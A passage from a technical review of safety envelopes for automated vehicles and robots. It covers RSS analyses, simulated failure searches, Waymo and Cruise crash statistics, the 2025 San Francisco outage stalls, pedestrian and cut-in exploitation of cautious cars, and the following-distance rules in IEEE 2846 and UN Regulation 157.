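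The first tests on physical machines used a simpler robot that drove slowly in a straight line. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) presented the toolchain that produced these monitors and tried it on commodity robot hardware. The toolchain uses three theorem provers to check that the safety guarantee still holds after translation into machine code. The robot's model lets it drive at up to V if it is at least TV from its destination, where T is the longest time between decisions, and otherwise makes it stop instantly. No real robot can stop instantly, but the error is small at low speed. The 2019 paper describes this model as overly simplistic and adds acceleration and curves to correct this.

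### Applying RSS to typical crashes on paper

Mobileye first tested RSS for cars without a simulator. In 2007 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published a list of 37 typical pre-crash situations, which together account for about 99.4 per cent of light-vehicle crashes. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* applies the RSS rules to the listed situations that involve more than one road user.

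The study tests whether RSS assigns blame to the same party as a human observer would. Under RSS, the rear driver is at fault in a rear-end crash, and the driver who changed lanes is at fault in a crash after a cut-in that was too close. Mobileye's staff supplied the human judgement themselves, without consulting court decisions, insurers' findings or a panel of drivers. They also left out loss of control, vehicle failure and crashes with stationary objects. The comparison could reveal a gap in the rules or an odd verdict, but not how many of these crashes a car using RSS would avoid.

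RSS produced one odd result. Suppose a car without priority pulls out at a junction, and the car with priority has enough room to stop but fails to do so. RSS assigns all the blame to the car with priority. Mobileye concedes that people would often put part of the blame on the car that pulled out, but replies that RSS only has to be sound for the automated car, meaning that it must never clear that car when people would blame it. This defence holds if the automated car has priority, but not if the automated car is the one that pulled out, because RSS then clears it when people would often partly blame it.

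In the study, the ordinary pedestrian rule also becomes restrictive when a child may be hidden behind a parked car. A front camera may not detect the child until the car is 0.3 metres away. Mobileye calculates that a car following the rule would have to stay below 1 m/s, even if it passed 5 metres to the side of the parked cars. It considers this too defensive and uses a different test, under which the car is not responsible for a collision if it was driving at a reasonable speed, did not accelerate during its response time and then braked. Its average speed between the child's appearance and the collision must also be lower than the child's.

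This is still a demanding rule. A child who runs out at 10 km/h from 5 metres to the side reaches the car's path in 1.8 seconds, and the car may travel at most 5 metres in that time. A car with a response time of 0.6 seconds and braking of 6 m/s² can stay within that distance only if it was driving at less than 18 km/h, in which case it has already stopped when the child arrives. If the child starts from 1 metre to the side, the limit is 10 km/h. A car driving past at 30 km/h would be responsible in both cases.

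### Cut-ins and the careful driver

In a reckless cut-in, the other driver has already broken the RSS rules, so the proof no longer rules out a collision, though the automated car may still be able to prevent one. In *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), Mattas, Albano and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre compared four models that classify such situations as preventable or unpreventable. Two come from a United Nations regulation for automated lane keeping on motorways, which then covered speeds of up to 60 km/h. The third is a simulated driver that obeys RSS. The fourth, the researchers' own Fuzzy Safety Model, grades danger on a sliding scale and brakes in proportion.

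The models differ in when they react and how hard they brake. In this example, an automated car is travelling at 60 km/h when another car cuts in at a steady 24 km/h, so the gap closes at 10 m/s. The last column gives the smallest gap, measured when the danger is recognised, at which each model avoids a collision.

| Model | Recognises danger when | Response | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation's formula | The other car is 0.3 m inside the lane | 0.35 s, then 6 m/s² | 11.8 m |
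| Careful human driver | The other car has moved 0.72 m beyond its normal wandering | 0.75 s, then 0.6 s to build up to 7.6 m/s² | 16.4 m |
| RSS driver (0.6 s, 6 m/s², no acceleration) | Both RSS distances are unsafe | 0.6 s, then 6 m/s² | 14.3 m |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | Its danger measures begin to rise | Mild braking that increases with the danger | No fixed value |

The gaps cannot be used to rank the models, because the models start counting at different moments. RSS also requires a much larger gap than its driver needs here. With the example's values at 100 km/h, it classes any gap below 40 metres as unsafe, because the car cutting in might also brake hard.

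Mattas and colleagues compared the models with human driving in the highD recordings and found that the regulation's models sometimes do not account for drivers' ability to prevent an accident by driving defensively. The careful driver model, for instance, never begins emergency braking while the time to collision is more than 2 seconds. The fuzzy model brakes gently earlier and so avoids the need to brake hard later. Mattas and colleagues designed the fuzzy model, which performed best, but they cite independent support from an earlier study of 200 cut-ins in Shanghai, which also found that drivers anticipate danger and act before it becomes acute.

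Ordinary traffic contains few emergencies, however, so agreement with highD is weak evidence of how a benchmark performs in them, which is when it matters most. Later simulations replayed real near-crashes caused by cut-ins, with the regulation's models in place of the drivers. By then the regulation included the fuzzy model as well as the careful driver model. Neither behaved like the competent and careful driver it is meant to represent. In critical situations, one generally reacted later than people did, and the other, presumably the fuzzy model given its design, reacted substantially earlier.

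A benchmark model that reacts late sets too low a standard for a car that has to match it, because it classes as unpreventable some crashes that a good driver would have prevented. One that reacts unusually early sets a standard that few people meet, which may be desirable for safety but cannot be justified as the performance of a careful human. Both models can only brake, whereas a driver may also steer away.

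In a near-crash, by definition, the driver avoided a collision. Replaying near-crashes can therefore reveal cases where a model would have crashed and the driver did not, but it cannot show whether the model would prevent the crashes that drivers fail to avoid.

### Searching for runs that fail

Most randomly chosen test runs are uneventful, so several groups have used algorithms to search for runs in which a controller fails, with RSS as the pass criterion. These tests use RSS only to evaluate other controllers' driving, not to intervene in it.

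Gassmann and colleagues wrote an open RSS library for Baidu Apollo that also works with the driving simulator CARLA, according to Lin and colleagues. They add that this work focused on the software for the distances. The library can be used to evaluate RSS during a simulation, which is different from measuring how many collisions the rules prevent.

*Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (Karunakaran, Worrall and Nebot, 2020) used the RSS distance to test a simple collision-avoidance system that comes with CARLA. In each run, a simulated car approached a crossing while a pedestrian walked across. A learning algorithm controlled the pedestrian and received a reward for every time step in which the car was closer to the pedestrian than the RSS distance. A run counted as a failure if the car was too close in at least a quarter of the time steps,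 and 2,723 of the 10,000 runs failed.

This figure combines early runs, in which the pedestrian moved at random, with later ones, in which the algorithm had learned what causes trouble. The pedestrian could also switch between standing still and running at 10 m/s from one step to the next, which no person can do. The figure is therefore not the probability that the system fails on a real street. The researchers did not separate runs with movements a person could make from the rest, but they note that a typical failure involved a pedestrian walking at about 2 m/s who was still in the road when the car arrived.

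The system's sensor range of 10 metres may explain many of the failures. With the values of the RSS example, a car driving faster than about 19 km/h needs more than 10 metres to stop. Above that speed, it is already too close when it first detects the pedestrian, so no braking strategy could pass the test at that moment. The scoring also doesn't reliably reveal collisions. A collision ended the run and earned the algorithm no reward, but the run could still pass if the car had kept its distance for most of the time before the crash.

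Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos (2020), in *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules*, compared RSS with a simpler rule that a car must never come too close to another. They simulated a car on a straight three-lane highway with two other cars that manoeuvred at random, and judged each of 1,000 random 10-second runs by both criteria.

| | Kept the plain rule | Broke the plain rule |
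|---|---|---|
| Kept RSS | 387 | 384 |
| Broke RSS | 19 | 210 |

Hekmatnejad and colleagues regard the 384 runs that broke only the plain rule as meaningless tests, because the other cars were responsible. They consider the 19 runs that broke only RSS useful, because the car drove dangerously and avoided breaking the plain rule only by luck. This is a sensible use of a rule about responsibility, since counting every close encounter would blame the controller when other cars swerve into its vehicle.

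Hekmatnejad and colleagues chose parameters that weaken their result. They assume that the car ahead brakes at no more than 2.5 m/s² and that the car behind brakes at no less than 4 m/s², the reverse of what the RSS formula needs. With these values, two cars driving at 72 km/h need no gap at all, whereas swapping the values gives a safe distance of 60 metres. The tested car may therefore have been following too closely in some of the 384 discarded runs. Hekmatnejad and colleagues say the values are for demonstration and may be unrealistic. The plain rule is no more reliable as a baseline, because it also counts near misses as violations.

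Of the 229 runs that broke RSS, 135 did so mainly through sideways movement, either by accelerating too hard towards another car or by failing to stop drifting. Only two did so mainly because of the distance to the car ahead, as would be expected if the required distance was often zero.

The researchers also used an optimiser to search for failures. When it searched for violations of the plain rule, 59 per cent of its runs also broke RSS. When it searched for violations of RSS, only 17 per cent did, fewer than the 23 per cent in random runs. The RSS search had only 350 runs instead of 1,000, but its results do not suggest that RSS is a good guide for finding failures, and in this experiment RSS was more useful for sorting them afterwards.

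Both groups let the other road users move almost without limits. Their tests can show that a car reacts badly to strange behaviour, but a failed run does not show that the RSS proof is wrong, since neither the tested car nor the others were following RSS. The simulations in *Slow Down, Move Over* include a run that meets the conditions of the proof. Two oncoming cars accelerate towards each other as hard as the model allows, then make the proper response and stop without touching. They stop much further apart if the assumed response time is 6 seconds instead of 1. The run agrees with the proof but adds little to it, because the simulated cars move exactly as the model prescribes.

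### The cost to traffic

An envelope can pass every safety test and still be unusable because it slows everyone down. In *Vision Zero*, Mobileye claims that its proposed driver-assistance system would prevent almost all crashes without reducing road throughput. It contrasts this with measures such as lowering the speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h, which lengthens journeys by about two-thirds.

Neither the paper's claim about crashes nor its claim about throughput rests on a test. The paper cites a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that existing emergency braking systems reduce front-to-rear crashes with injuries by 64 per cent. Mobileye estimates that its system would eliminate about 99 per cent of front-to-rear crashes. It reaches the same figure for crashes in general by assuming that every car has the full system and that the system fails in one dangerous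 situation in a hundred. The paper contains no traffic simulation, and bases its claim about throughput on the argument that the system intervenes gently and only when a driver is being careless.

Gentle braking requires a larger gap, however. The system increases braking from zero to b at a fixed rate, the jerk. The paper gives a formula for this gap but no value for the jerk. The table applies the formula at 100 km/h, with b = 6 m/s² and a car ahead that may brake at 8 m/s². The last column shows the maximum number of cars per hour that could pass in one lane if each is 4.5 metres long and keeps exactly the required gap.

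| Braking of the rear car | Gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Original RSS example | 48 m | 1,890 |
| Increases by 4 m/s² each second | 36 m | 2,450 |
| Increases by 2 m/s² each second | 55 m | 1,670 |
| Increases by 1 m/s² each second | 90 m | 1,050 |

At this speed, traffic with one-second gaps would reach 3,100 cars per hour, and traffic with two-second gaps would reach 1,660. The claim that throughput does not suffer is therefore plausible on a road where people already keep two seconds, provided that the system may brake fairly abruptly. It is implausible on a crowded motorway with one-second gaps, because the system would have to slow many drivers down to widen the gaps. The formula also assumes that the system responds instantly, and each tenth of a second of delay would add 2.8 metres to the required gap.

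Other researchers are less optimistic about traffic flow. The study of driving in Shanghai, for example, found the RSS distance overly conservative. Lin and colleagues built RSS distances into a motion planner and compared it in simulation with two planners that did not use them.

In the first test, a car had to merge from a side lane close to another car on the main lane. Lin and colleagues report that their planner shortened the merging distance by 53 per cent and the merging time by 74 per cent when the two cars exchanged messages and the other car slowed down to make room. Without that help, the distance fell by 20 per cent, from 160 to 128 metres, and the time by 63 per cent, from 12.8 to 4.8 seconds. The merging car achieved this by speeding up to about 30 m/s, although the car on the main lane was aiming for 22 m/s. The planner may therefore lose this advantage where a speed limit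 applies.

In the second test, a car ahead braked suddenly while a line of vehicles approached in the next lane. One of the planners without RSS swerved into that lane and forced the line to slow from 80 to 30 km/h within three seconds. The other stopped without disturbing the line. The RSS planner without communication slowed to 18 km/h, let the line pass and then changed lanes. With communication, it slowed only to 60 km/h before joining the line.

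These runs suggest that a car can respect RSS distances without blocking a merge or an emergency lane change. But they covered only one set-up of each kind. The planners also differed in how they shaped paths and chose speeds, not just in their use of RSS, so the results cannot be credited to RSS alone. The other vehicles either cooperated or held their course. A driver who speeds up to close the gap would be a harder test of both safety and flow.

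## Crash records and street observations

Most robotaxi companies do not publish their safety envelopes, so outsiders cannot check whether a car that crashed was keeping the distance its envelope required. They therefore cannot use crash records to test the proofs, but they can test two assumptions behind the proofs: that people stay within the specified limits, and that stopping is a safe response when the software's confidence is low.

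The most detailed crash records come from the United States, where NHTSA has required companies since 2021 to report crashes of automated vehicles on public roads. Until June 2025, companies had to report even the slightest contact. Human drivers often don't report minor crashes, so researchers have to filter the company reports before comparing automated vehicles with human drivers.

### Injury crashes by type

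By June 2026, cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It uses the method of a peer-reviewed study by Kusano and colleagues (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles. The table shows the main types of crash that injured anyone, regardless of fault.

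| Type of crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Across all crash types, Waymo's cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than expected and 95 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes (3 instead of about 58). The reduction was smallest for front-to-rear crashes, which make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of human drivers' injury crashes.

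The human figures include a correction for the roughly 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without it, the overall reduction would still be about 74 per cent. The reduction in front-to-rear crashes would shrink to about 23 per cent, assuming that the same share of every crash type goes unreported.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reached a similar overall result with a different method in *Rise of the machines*, an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They read the descriptions of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68 per cent lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 35 per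 cent lower in San Francisco, but 3 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so fewer people could be injured. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimates that empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the apparent difference in how often crashes of driverless and human-driven cars cause injury. The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it shows that the cars improve on average driving, but not that they match a careful driver.

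The data are too sparse to compare deaths. At the rate in the study by Teoh and colleagues, human drivers would have had only about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think a direct demonstration of safety would need 30 billion miles, more than 100 times as many.

### Hitting others from behind

The first RSS rule is not to hit anyone from behind, the type of crash that a car can best prevent by keeping its distance. Teoh and colleagues found two two-vehicle crashes in which a driverless Waymo rear-ended the other vehicle. Human drivers would have had about 22 over the same mileage, so Waymo's rate was 91 per cent lower (95 per cent confidence interval 63 to 98 per cent).

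Jang included every company that files federal reports. Among rear-end crashes serious enough to involve an injury, a tow or an airbag, driverless cars hit another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them. For human drivers the ratio is one to one. Without Waymo, the ratio for driverless cars is similar, at one to seven, but there are so few crashes that the true ratio could be as low as zero or almost as high as one to two.

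One would expect this from cars that keep an RSS distance, but other explanations fit too. A car that follows more closely and always pays attention would also hit few others, because drivers ahead rarely brake as hard as the formula allows for. The Waymo cars that Teoh and colleagues studied also did not drive on motorways, where following distance matters most because speeds are high.

An automated vehicle can lose its following distance when another driver cuts in. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven with trained operators on board. In that record, Waymo's software rear-ended another vehicle only once, and only in simulation, after the other driver cut in and braked immediately, possibly out of hostility. Under RSS, the driver who cuts in is responsible for such a collision.

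Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars in 13 two-vehicle crashes, a rate 40 per cent below that for human drivers, although the confidence interval just includes no difference. These figures give no evidence that cautious cars are rear-ended more often than human-driven ones. The improvement over human drivers was also smaller where the car had less control, which fits the larger Waymo dataset.

Abrupt braking could still cause some of these crashes. Jang points out that it would lead others to hit the driverless car more often, which would make the car's own record of hitting others look better by comparison. The companies' descriptions may also be slanted. In 26 crashes, the contact area showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but a language model that read only the company's description classified 7 of these crashes the same way. Jang therefore used the contact areas to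 calculate the rear-end ratio, whereas Teoh and colleagues used the descriptions.

### Cars that were standing still

Passive safety requires a robot to be stationary whenever a collision happens. Teoh and colleagues analysed 736 crashes after removing duplicates and irrelevant incidents. The automated vehicle was stationary in 429 of them, or 58 per cent. The share was lower in more serious crashes. It was 44 per cent in the 64 driverless Waymo crashes that someone might have reported to the police, and 32 per cent in 41 comparable crashes involving Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company.

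These cars clearly do not have passive safety in the strict sense, which would be impractical on a road. But they are stationary in some kinds of crash far more often than human-driven cars in the same position. Jang gives these shares:

| Type of crash | Automated car stationary | Human-driven car stationary |
|---|---|---|
| Sideswipe, same direction | 65% | 6% |
| One vehicle turns into the other's path | 42% | 5% |
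| Paths cross at a junction | 20% | 0.4% |
| Rear-end | 52% | 65% |

The first three rows have two possible explanations, which a count of stationary cars cannot distinguish. The automated car may have detected the danger and stopped before contact, as a passively safe robot would, which would be a success for the fallback manoeuvre. Or the car may have used the manoeuvre too readily, stopping where a human driver would have kept moving, and another driver then scraped it while passing.

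Individual crash reports help a little. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* reviews 38 Waymo crashes between July 2024 and February 2025 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 16 of them, another vehicle hit a stationary Waymo or caused a pile-up involving one, and ten of these 16 were rear-end crashes. The review found Waymo clearly at fault in one of the 38 crashes and possibly at fault in three others.

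Later reports include two crashes that no following distance or braking rule would have prevented, because the other driver broke every limit an envelope could reasonably assume. In one from Scottsdale in June 2026, reposted by The Machine Record in *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, a speeding SUV crossed two lanes and hit a Waymo waiting at a red light. In Los Angeles in September, according to another report on The Machine Record, an SUV crossed a junction at high speed against the direction of traffic. It hit a Waymo head-on as the Waymo was slowing down and pushed it back into a streetlight.

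In July 2026, a car making a U-turn in Miami Beach hit and seriously injured a cyclist. The Machine Record also reposted the report of this crash, because the impact threw the bicycle against a stationary Waymo. The Waymo would not be at fault under either passive safety or RSS. Injury statistics that ignore fault can include such cases and so overstate how often automated cars cause harm.

### When the fallback is the danger

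The proofs assume that a stopped vehicle is safe and can stay where it is. Several incidents have shown that a car's default manoeuvre can itself cause harm.

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her with it, which probably injured her further, according to Teoh and colleagues. Cruise ended its driverless service that month.

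The Cruise car should have stayed still, although pulling over is a sensible default after a minor collision because it clears the lane. The distance test for ground robots would have required the car to stay still, since its distance from the pedestrian was zero, but only if the software had detected that she was there. Even a proved fallback depends on accurate perception to trigger it. Under RSS, the first driver might have been to blame for the collision, but that would not have made it safe for the Cruise car to move again.

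Staying still can be just as harmful when the car blocks someone else. In an article for The Conversation, the computer scientist Barry Brown writes that self-driving cars tend to stop in the road whenever something seems wrong, and he mentions cases near emergency vehicles. Passive friendly safety would not prevent a car from blocking an ambulance, because it only requires the car to leave the ambulance enough room to stop.

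The largest failure of this kind came on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports more than 1,500 Waymo stalls at dark junctions and in traffic lanes. Staff had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, and one of them delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. San Francisco's transport agency, the SFMTA, told the state regulator that the city's records were incomplete, so the effect on emergency crews may have been greater.

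Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where cars take turns. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports the company's statement that its cars successfully handled 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. But the cars sometimes request confirmation before crossing, and Waymo said the outage produced more of these requests than it could answer, according to Smart Cities Dive. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, which showed the risk of cars losing contact with remote staff.

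Such a system can fail quickly when requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suppose that staff can answer 100 requests a minute. If cars send 90, most get an answer quickly, but if they send 110, the backlog grows by ten every minute, and after an hour a new request has to wait six minutes. A car that waits six minutes at a junction also blocks the traffic behind it, which may cause other cars to ask for help.

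The safety proofs do not cover this problem because each concerns only one vehicle and the road users around it. Stopping and asking is cautious when one car does it, but it becomes a hazard when hundreds do it at once for the same reason. Axios warns that frozen robotaxis could create the same hazard in an earthquake, flood or fire. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) links to a report that Waymo suspended service in Atlanta when its cars could not cope with floods.

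### Misunderstandings at the kerb

Crash reports leave out most of what happens between cautious cars and the people around them. Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen (2023) studied these encounters in *The Halting Problem*, using 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos (University of Copenhagen, 2023). People choose which videos to post, so the study can show how encounters go wrong but not how often.

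WordDisk describes a video in which a self-driving car slows down for a family at the roadside. The two adults wave it on, but it stops beside them for 11 seconds. When the family starts to cross, the car drives off and they jump back onto the pavement. Brown attributes the problem to the car's failure to interpret the family's signals.

The passive distance test would have kept the car still. If people walk at up to 1.6 m/s, and the car accelerates at 2 m/s², brakes at 6 m/s² and takes 0.6 seconds to respond, it may set off only when nobody is within 1.8 metres. This would have protected the family, but they were waiting for the car to leave, so neither would have moved. A human driver would have understood the wave and gone first.

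Brown's suggested remedy in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (2024) is for cars to communicate through the way they drive. He argues that a car can combine elements of driving behaviour to make and accept offers, show urgency and display preferences. A car could do this inside a safety envelope by choosing, from the actions the envelope allows, those that make its intentions clear, such as slowing down early to show that it will wait.

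### Cutting in ahead of automated cars

Drivers may also take advantage of automated cars once they learn that the cars give way. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, looked for this in recordings made by Waymo's cars. They compared 706 cut-ins by human drivers ahead of the Waymo with 3,172 ahead of other human drivers nearby.

Drivers who cut in left a median gap of 7.6 metres ahead of a Waymo and 9.6 metres ahead of a human driver. They cut in faster ahead of Waymos, but the difference in gaps remained almost as large when the researchers compared only vehicles at similar speeds. But gaps of less than 5 metres were less common ahead of Waymos, at 9 per cent of cut-ins compared with 14 per cent ahead of human drivers.

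Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that drivers may be deliberately exploiting a car that will yield, or may have learned that it brakes reliably and judge the risk accordingly. The researchers see support for exploitation in the fact that the drivers cutting in were typically travelling 7 km/h faster than the Waymo. But a driver who enters the lane ahead at a higher speed is moving away from the car behind. In 91 per cent of the cut-ins ahead of Waymos, the gap was not closing when the driver entered the lane, so these drivers may simply have needed less room. It is also impossible to tell from the recordings whether the drivers had noticed what kind of car it was.

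A field experiment by Soni and colleagues, which the paper cites, gives more direct evidence. Participants accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely when they interacted with an automated vehicle, and Soni and colleagues attributed this to the vehicle's defensive driving.

At the median speeds for cut-ins ahead of a Waymo, the RSS formula with its example values requires a gap of 15.4 metres. The typical gap is 7.6 metres, so the driver cutting in would usually be breaking the rules. If the software of the car behind can guarantee that the car won't accelerate during its response time, the required gap drops to 7.5 metres, and a typical cut-in is just about safe.

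Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that automated cars keep at least 2 metres of extra room. This would give the cars more time to react, but other drivers choose where to cut in, and a longer gap gives them more space to do it.

### Why people can stop a safe robot

A pedestrian who steps out in front of a human driver takes a risk, because the driver may be distracted or unwilling to stop. If being hit is 10,000 times as bad for the pedestrian as waiting, stepping out is worthwhile only when the chance that the driver fails to stop is less than one in 10,000. Almost all of this risk disappears if the car always stops when it can.

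Adam Millard-Ball made this argument with game theory in 2018. Alhuraish and colleagues summarise it as saying that if an automated vehicle always yields, others do best to take the gap whatever else happens. Scientific American, discussing a paper in the journal that published his work, predicts that pedestrians will learn this quickly and warns that traffic could become chaotic.

Such behaviour makes the worst case more common but does not weaken a worst-case guarantee, except where RSS assumes that pedestrians will wait. A ground robot still stops in time if someone repeatedly walks straight at it.

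Progress suffers in every case. Consider a car that can cross a pedestrian's path only when nobody will step out for T seconds. If people step out at random, on average λ times a second, the standard formula for waiting times at a gap gives

mean wait = (e^(λT) − 1 − λT)/λ

A modest change in pedestrians' behaviour can make a busy street impassable for an automated car, even though the car remains safe. Suppose the car needs 6 seconds in which nobody steps out, and 30 people a minute reach the kerb. If one in ten steps out, the mean wait is 1 second. It rises to 8 seconds if half of them do and to 32 seconds if they all do. If 60 people a minute reach the kerb and all step out, the mean wait is more than six minutes.

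Cut-ins cause much less delay. At 50 km/h, the RSS distance in the example is 21 metres. An automated car that restores this distance after another car cuts in ends up about 25 metres further back, which delays it by 1.8 seconds. Even 30 cut-ins would delay the journey by less than a minute. Repeated braking may annoy passengers, but the car will still arrive unless someone can keep it from moving at all.

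Small robots are easy to block. If people may walk at 1.6 m/s, someone standing 25 centimetres from the example ground robot limits its speed to 5 centimetres per second. A person could hold a delivery robot almost still indefinitely, either out of malice or because they hadn't noticed it. The federal crash reports don't show how often this happens because they record only collisions involving vehicles on public roads, which leaves out blocked journeys and warehouse robots.

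An operator whose vehicles keep getting stuck has a strong reason to make them more assertive. After the San Francisco power cut, Waymo promised updates that would let its cars cross junctions "more decisively", according to Reuters' *Waymo vows to improve emergency response protocols after San Francisco power outage* (2025). Smart Cities Dive reports that the updates give the cars more information about regional power cuts. With this information, a car may need to request confirmation less often when traffic lights are dark, and it can cross sooner without getting closer to anyone.

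Other ways of making cars more assertive would weaken the guarantee. An operator could assume that people walk more slowly or that pedestrians will wait. Its cars would then move more freely, but the guarantee would not cover anyone who broke those assumptions. The operator could also program cars to occasionally not stop, so that pedestrians are again unsure whether a car will yield, but a safety envelope forbids this. An operator that keeps the envelope has to reduce delays in other ways, for example by choosing routes that avoid crowds or that use crossings where a traffic light holds pedestrians back.

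## What standards and regulators adopted

Who sets the assumed limits on other people's behaviour determines whether an operator may relax them for its cars. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set them. By late 2026, regulators had set some values for automated lane keeping, and standards bodies had set a walking speed for people near industrial robots. But the main standard on road users' behaviour and the newest United Nations rules leave most of the values to manufacturers.

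### The assumptions in IEEE 2846

The engineering association IEEE published standard 2846 in April 2022. It lists the assumptions about other road users that an automated vehicle's safety model has to consider in a set of common driving situations. The following bounds, most of them samples, come from an IEEE overview (2022) written shortly before the standard was published.

| Situation | Bounds on the other road user |
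|---|---|
| Driving behind someone | Hardest braking |
| Driving next to someone | Highest sideways speed and acceleration, longest response time |
| Driving between two others | For the one behind: highest acceleration, weakest braking, longest response time |
| Pedestrian or cyclist crossing | Highest speed, fastest change of direction, longest response time |
| Oncoming road user | Highest acceleration, weakest braking, largest sideways deviation |
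| Junction, others visible | Hardest and weakest braking, fastest change of direction, longest response time |
| Junction, others hidden | Hardest braking, fastest change of direction, highest forward and sideways acceleration |

The standard gives each bound a symbol but no value. For example, a designer has to assume some maximum braking for the car ahead, but the standard does not specify whether this should be 6 or 10 m/s². It only requires the designer to cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which means behaviour that is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

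This definition sets no threshold for what is rare enough to ignore. A literature review that accompanies the standard lists pedestrian speeds from an average of 1.5 m/s on a crossing to a maximum of 12.4 m/s for someone running across a junction, about the top speed of the world's fastest sprinter. The example ground robot, driving at 1 m/s, needs 2.4 metres of clearance if V is 1.6 m/s and 14 metres if V is 12.4 m/s.

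The standard does not require anyone to use RSS, but it draws heavily on it. Jack Weast of Intel chaired the working group for more than two years, according to an IEEE status report (June 2022). The standard's symbols for response time, acceleration and braking are the ones Weast uses to explain RSS. Among other things, the standard expects a safety model to define a hazardous situation and "proper responses", which is an RSS term.

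The standard goes further than RSS on cars that follow behind. Under RSS, a car's main duty to the car behind it is not to brake harder than B. The standard also requires designers to consider the follower's weakest braking and slowest response, so they must ask whether that follower can stop at all.

IEEE has since extended the standard with an amendment, 2846a, which covers more situations and more types of road user, according to a status report from IEEE (2024). IEEE approved the amendment in 2025 and lists it as awaiting publication. A companion document, 3321, from IEEE (2024), describes ways to choose values for the assumptions and check them. Like the RSS proofs, the standard leaves out perception errors, and it offers no guarantee that the whole vehicle is safe.

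### The UN following distance

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. It has been in force since January 2021, and United Nations treaty records list 57 parties. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h, but the revised text, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), allows up to 130 km/h.

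Its general duty resembles RSS. The system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and it must avoid a collision if it can do so safely without causing another. The second requirement is almost the same as the fifth rule of RSS.

For speeds up to 60 km/h, the minimum following distance is the car's speed multiplied by a time gap that grows with speed. The table compares this distance with the RSS distance for two cars at the same speed, using the values from the 100 km/h example (0.6 s; 5, 6 and 8 m/s²).

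| Speed | UN time gap | UN distance | RSS | RSS, no acceleration during the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 1.1 s | 3.1 m | 4.9 m | 1.8 m |
| 20 km/h | 1.2 s | 6.7 m | 8.4 m | 4.0 m |
| 30 km/h | 1.3 s | 10.8 m | 12.3 m | 6.4 m |
| 40 km/h | 1.4 s | 15.6 m | 16.4 m | 9.2 m |
| 50 km/h | 1.5 s | 20.8 m | 20.9 m | 12.4 m |
| 60 km/h | 1.6 s | 26.7 m | 25.8 m | 15.8 m |

The UN rules require a gap of at least 2 metres, and buses and lorries must keep a larger one, up to 40 metres at 60 km/h. The UN formula has no braking terms, but its distances stay within 2 metres of the RSS distances.

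A separate clause requires the system to avoid hitting a car ahead that brakes as hard as it can, unless that car has just cut in and shortened the gap. The clause gives no figure for that braking. Weast's talk slides, *An Open, Transparent, technology neutral Industry-driven Approach to Safety*, list six cars whose braking ranges from 8.19 m/s² for a 1996 Honda Civic to 12.57 m/s² for a 2018 Porsche 911 GT3. All six can brake harder than the 8 m/s² in the RSS example. Read literally, the UN clause covers the Porsche too. A system that follows the Porsche at 60 km/h with the minimum gap, and brakes at 6 m/s², has to respond within 0.87 seconds.

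Above 60 km/h, the regulation refers to the minimum distances in each country's traffic rules. When regulators raised the speed limit for these systems, they did not extend the table.

### The cut-in formula

The cut-in rule is an envelope in miniature. The reference point is the moment when the intruding car's front wheel is 0.3 metres past the outer edge of the lane marking. The system must avoid a collision if

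- the car cutting in is slower and keeps its forward speed;
- its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the reference point; and
- at the reference point, the time to collision is greater than v_rel/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s, where v_rel is the closing speed.

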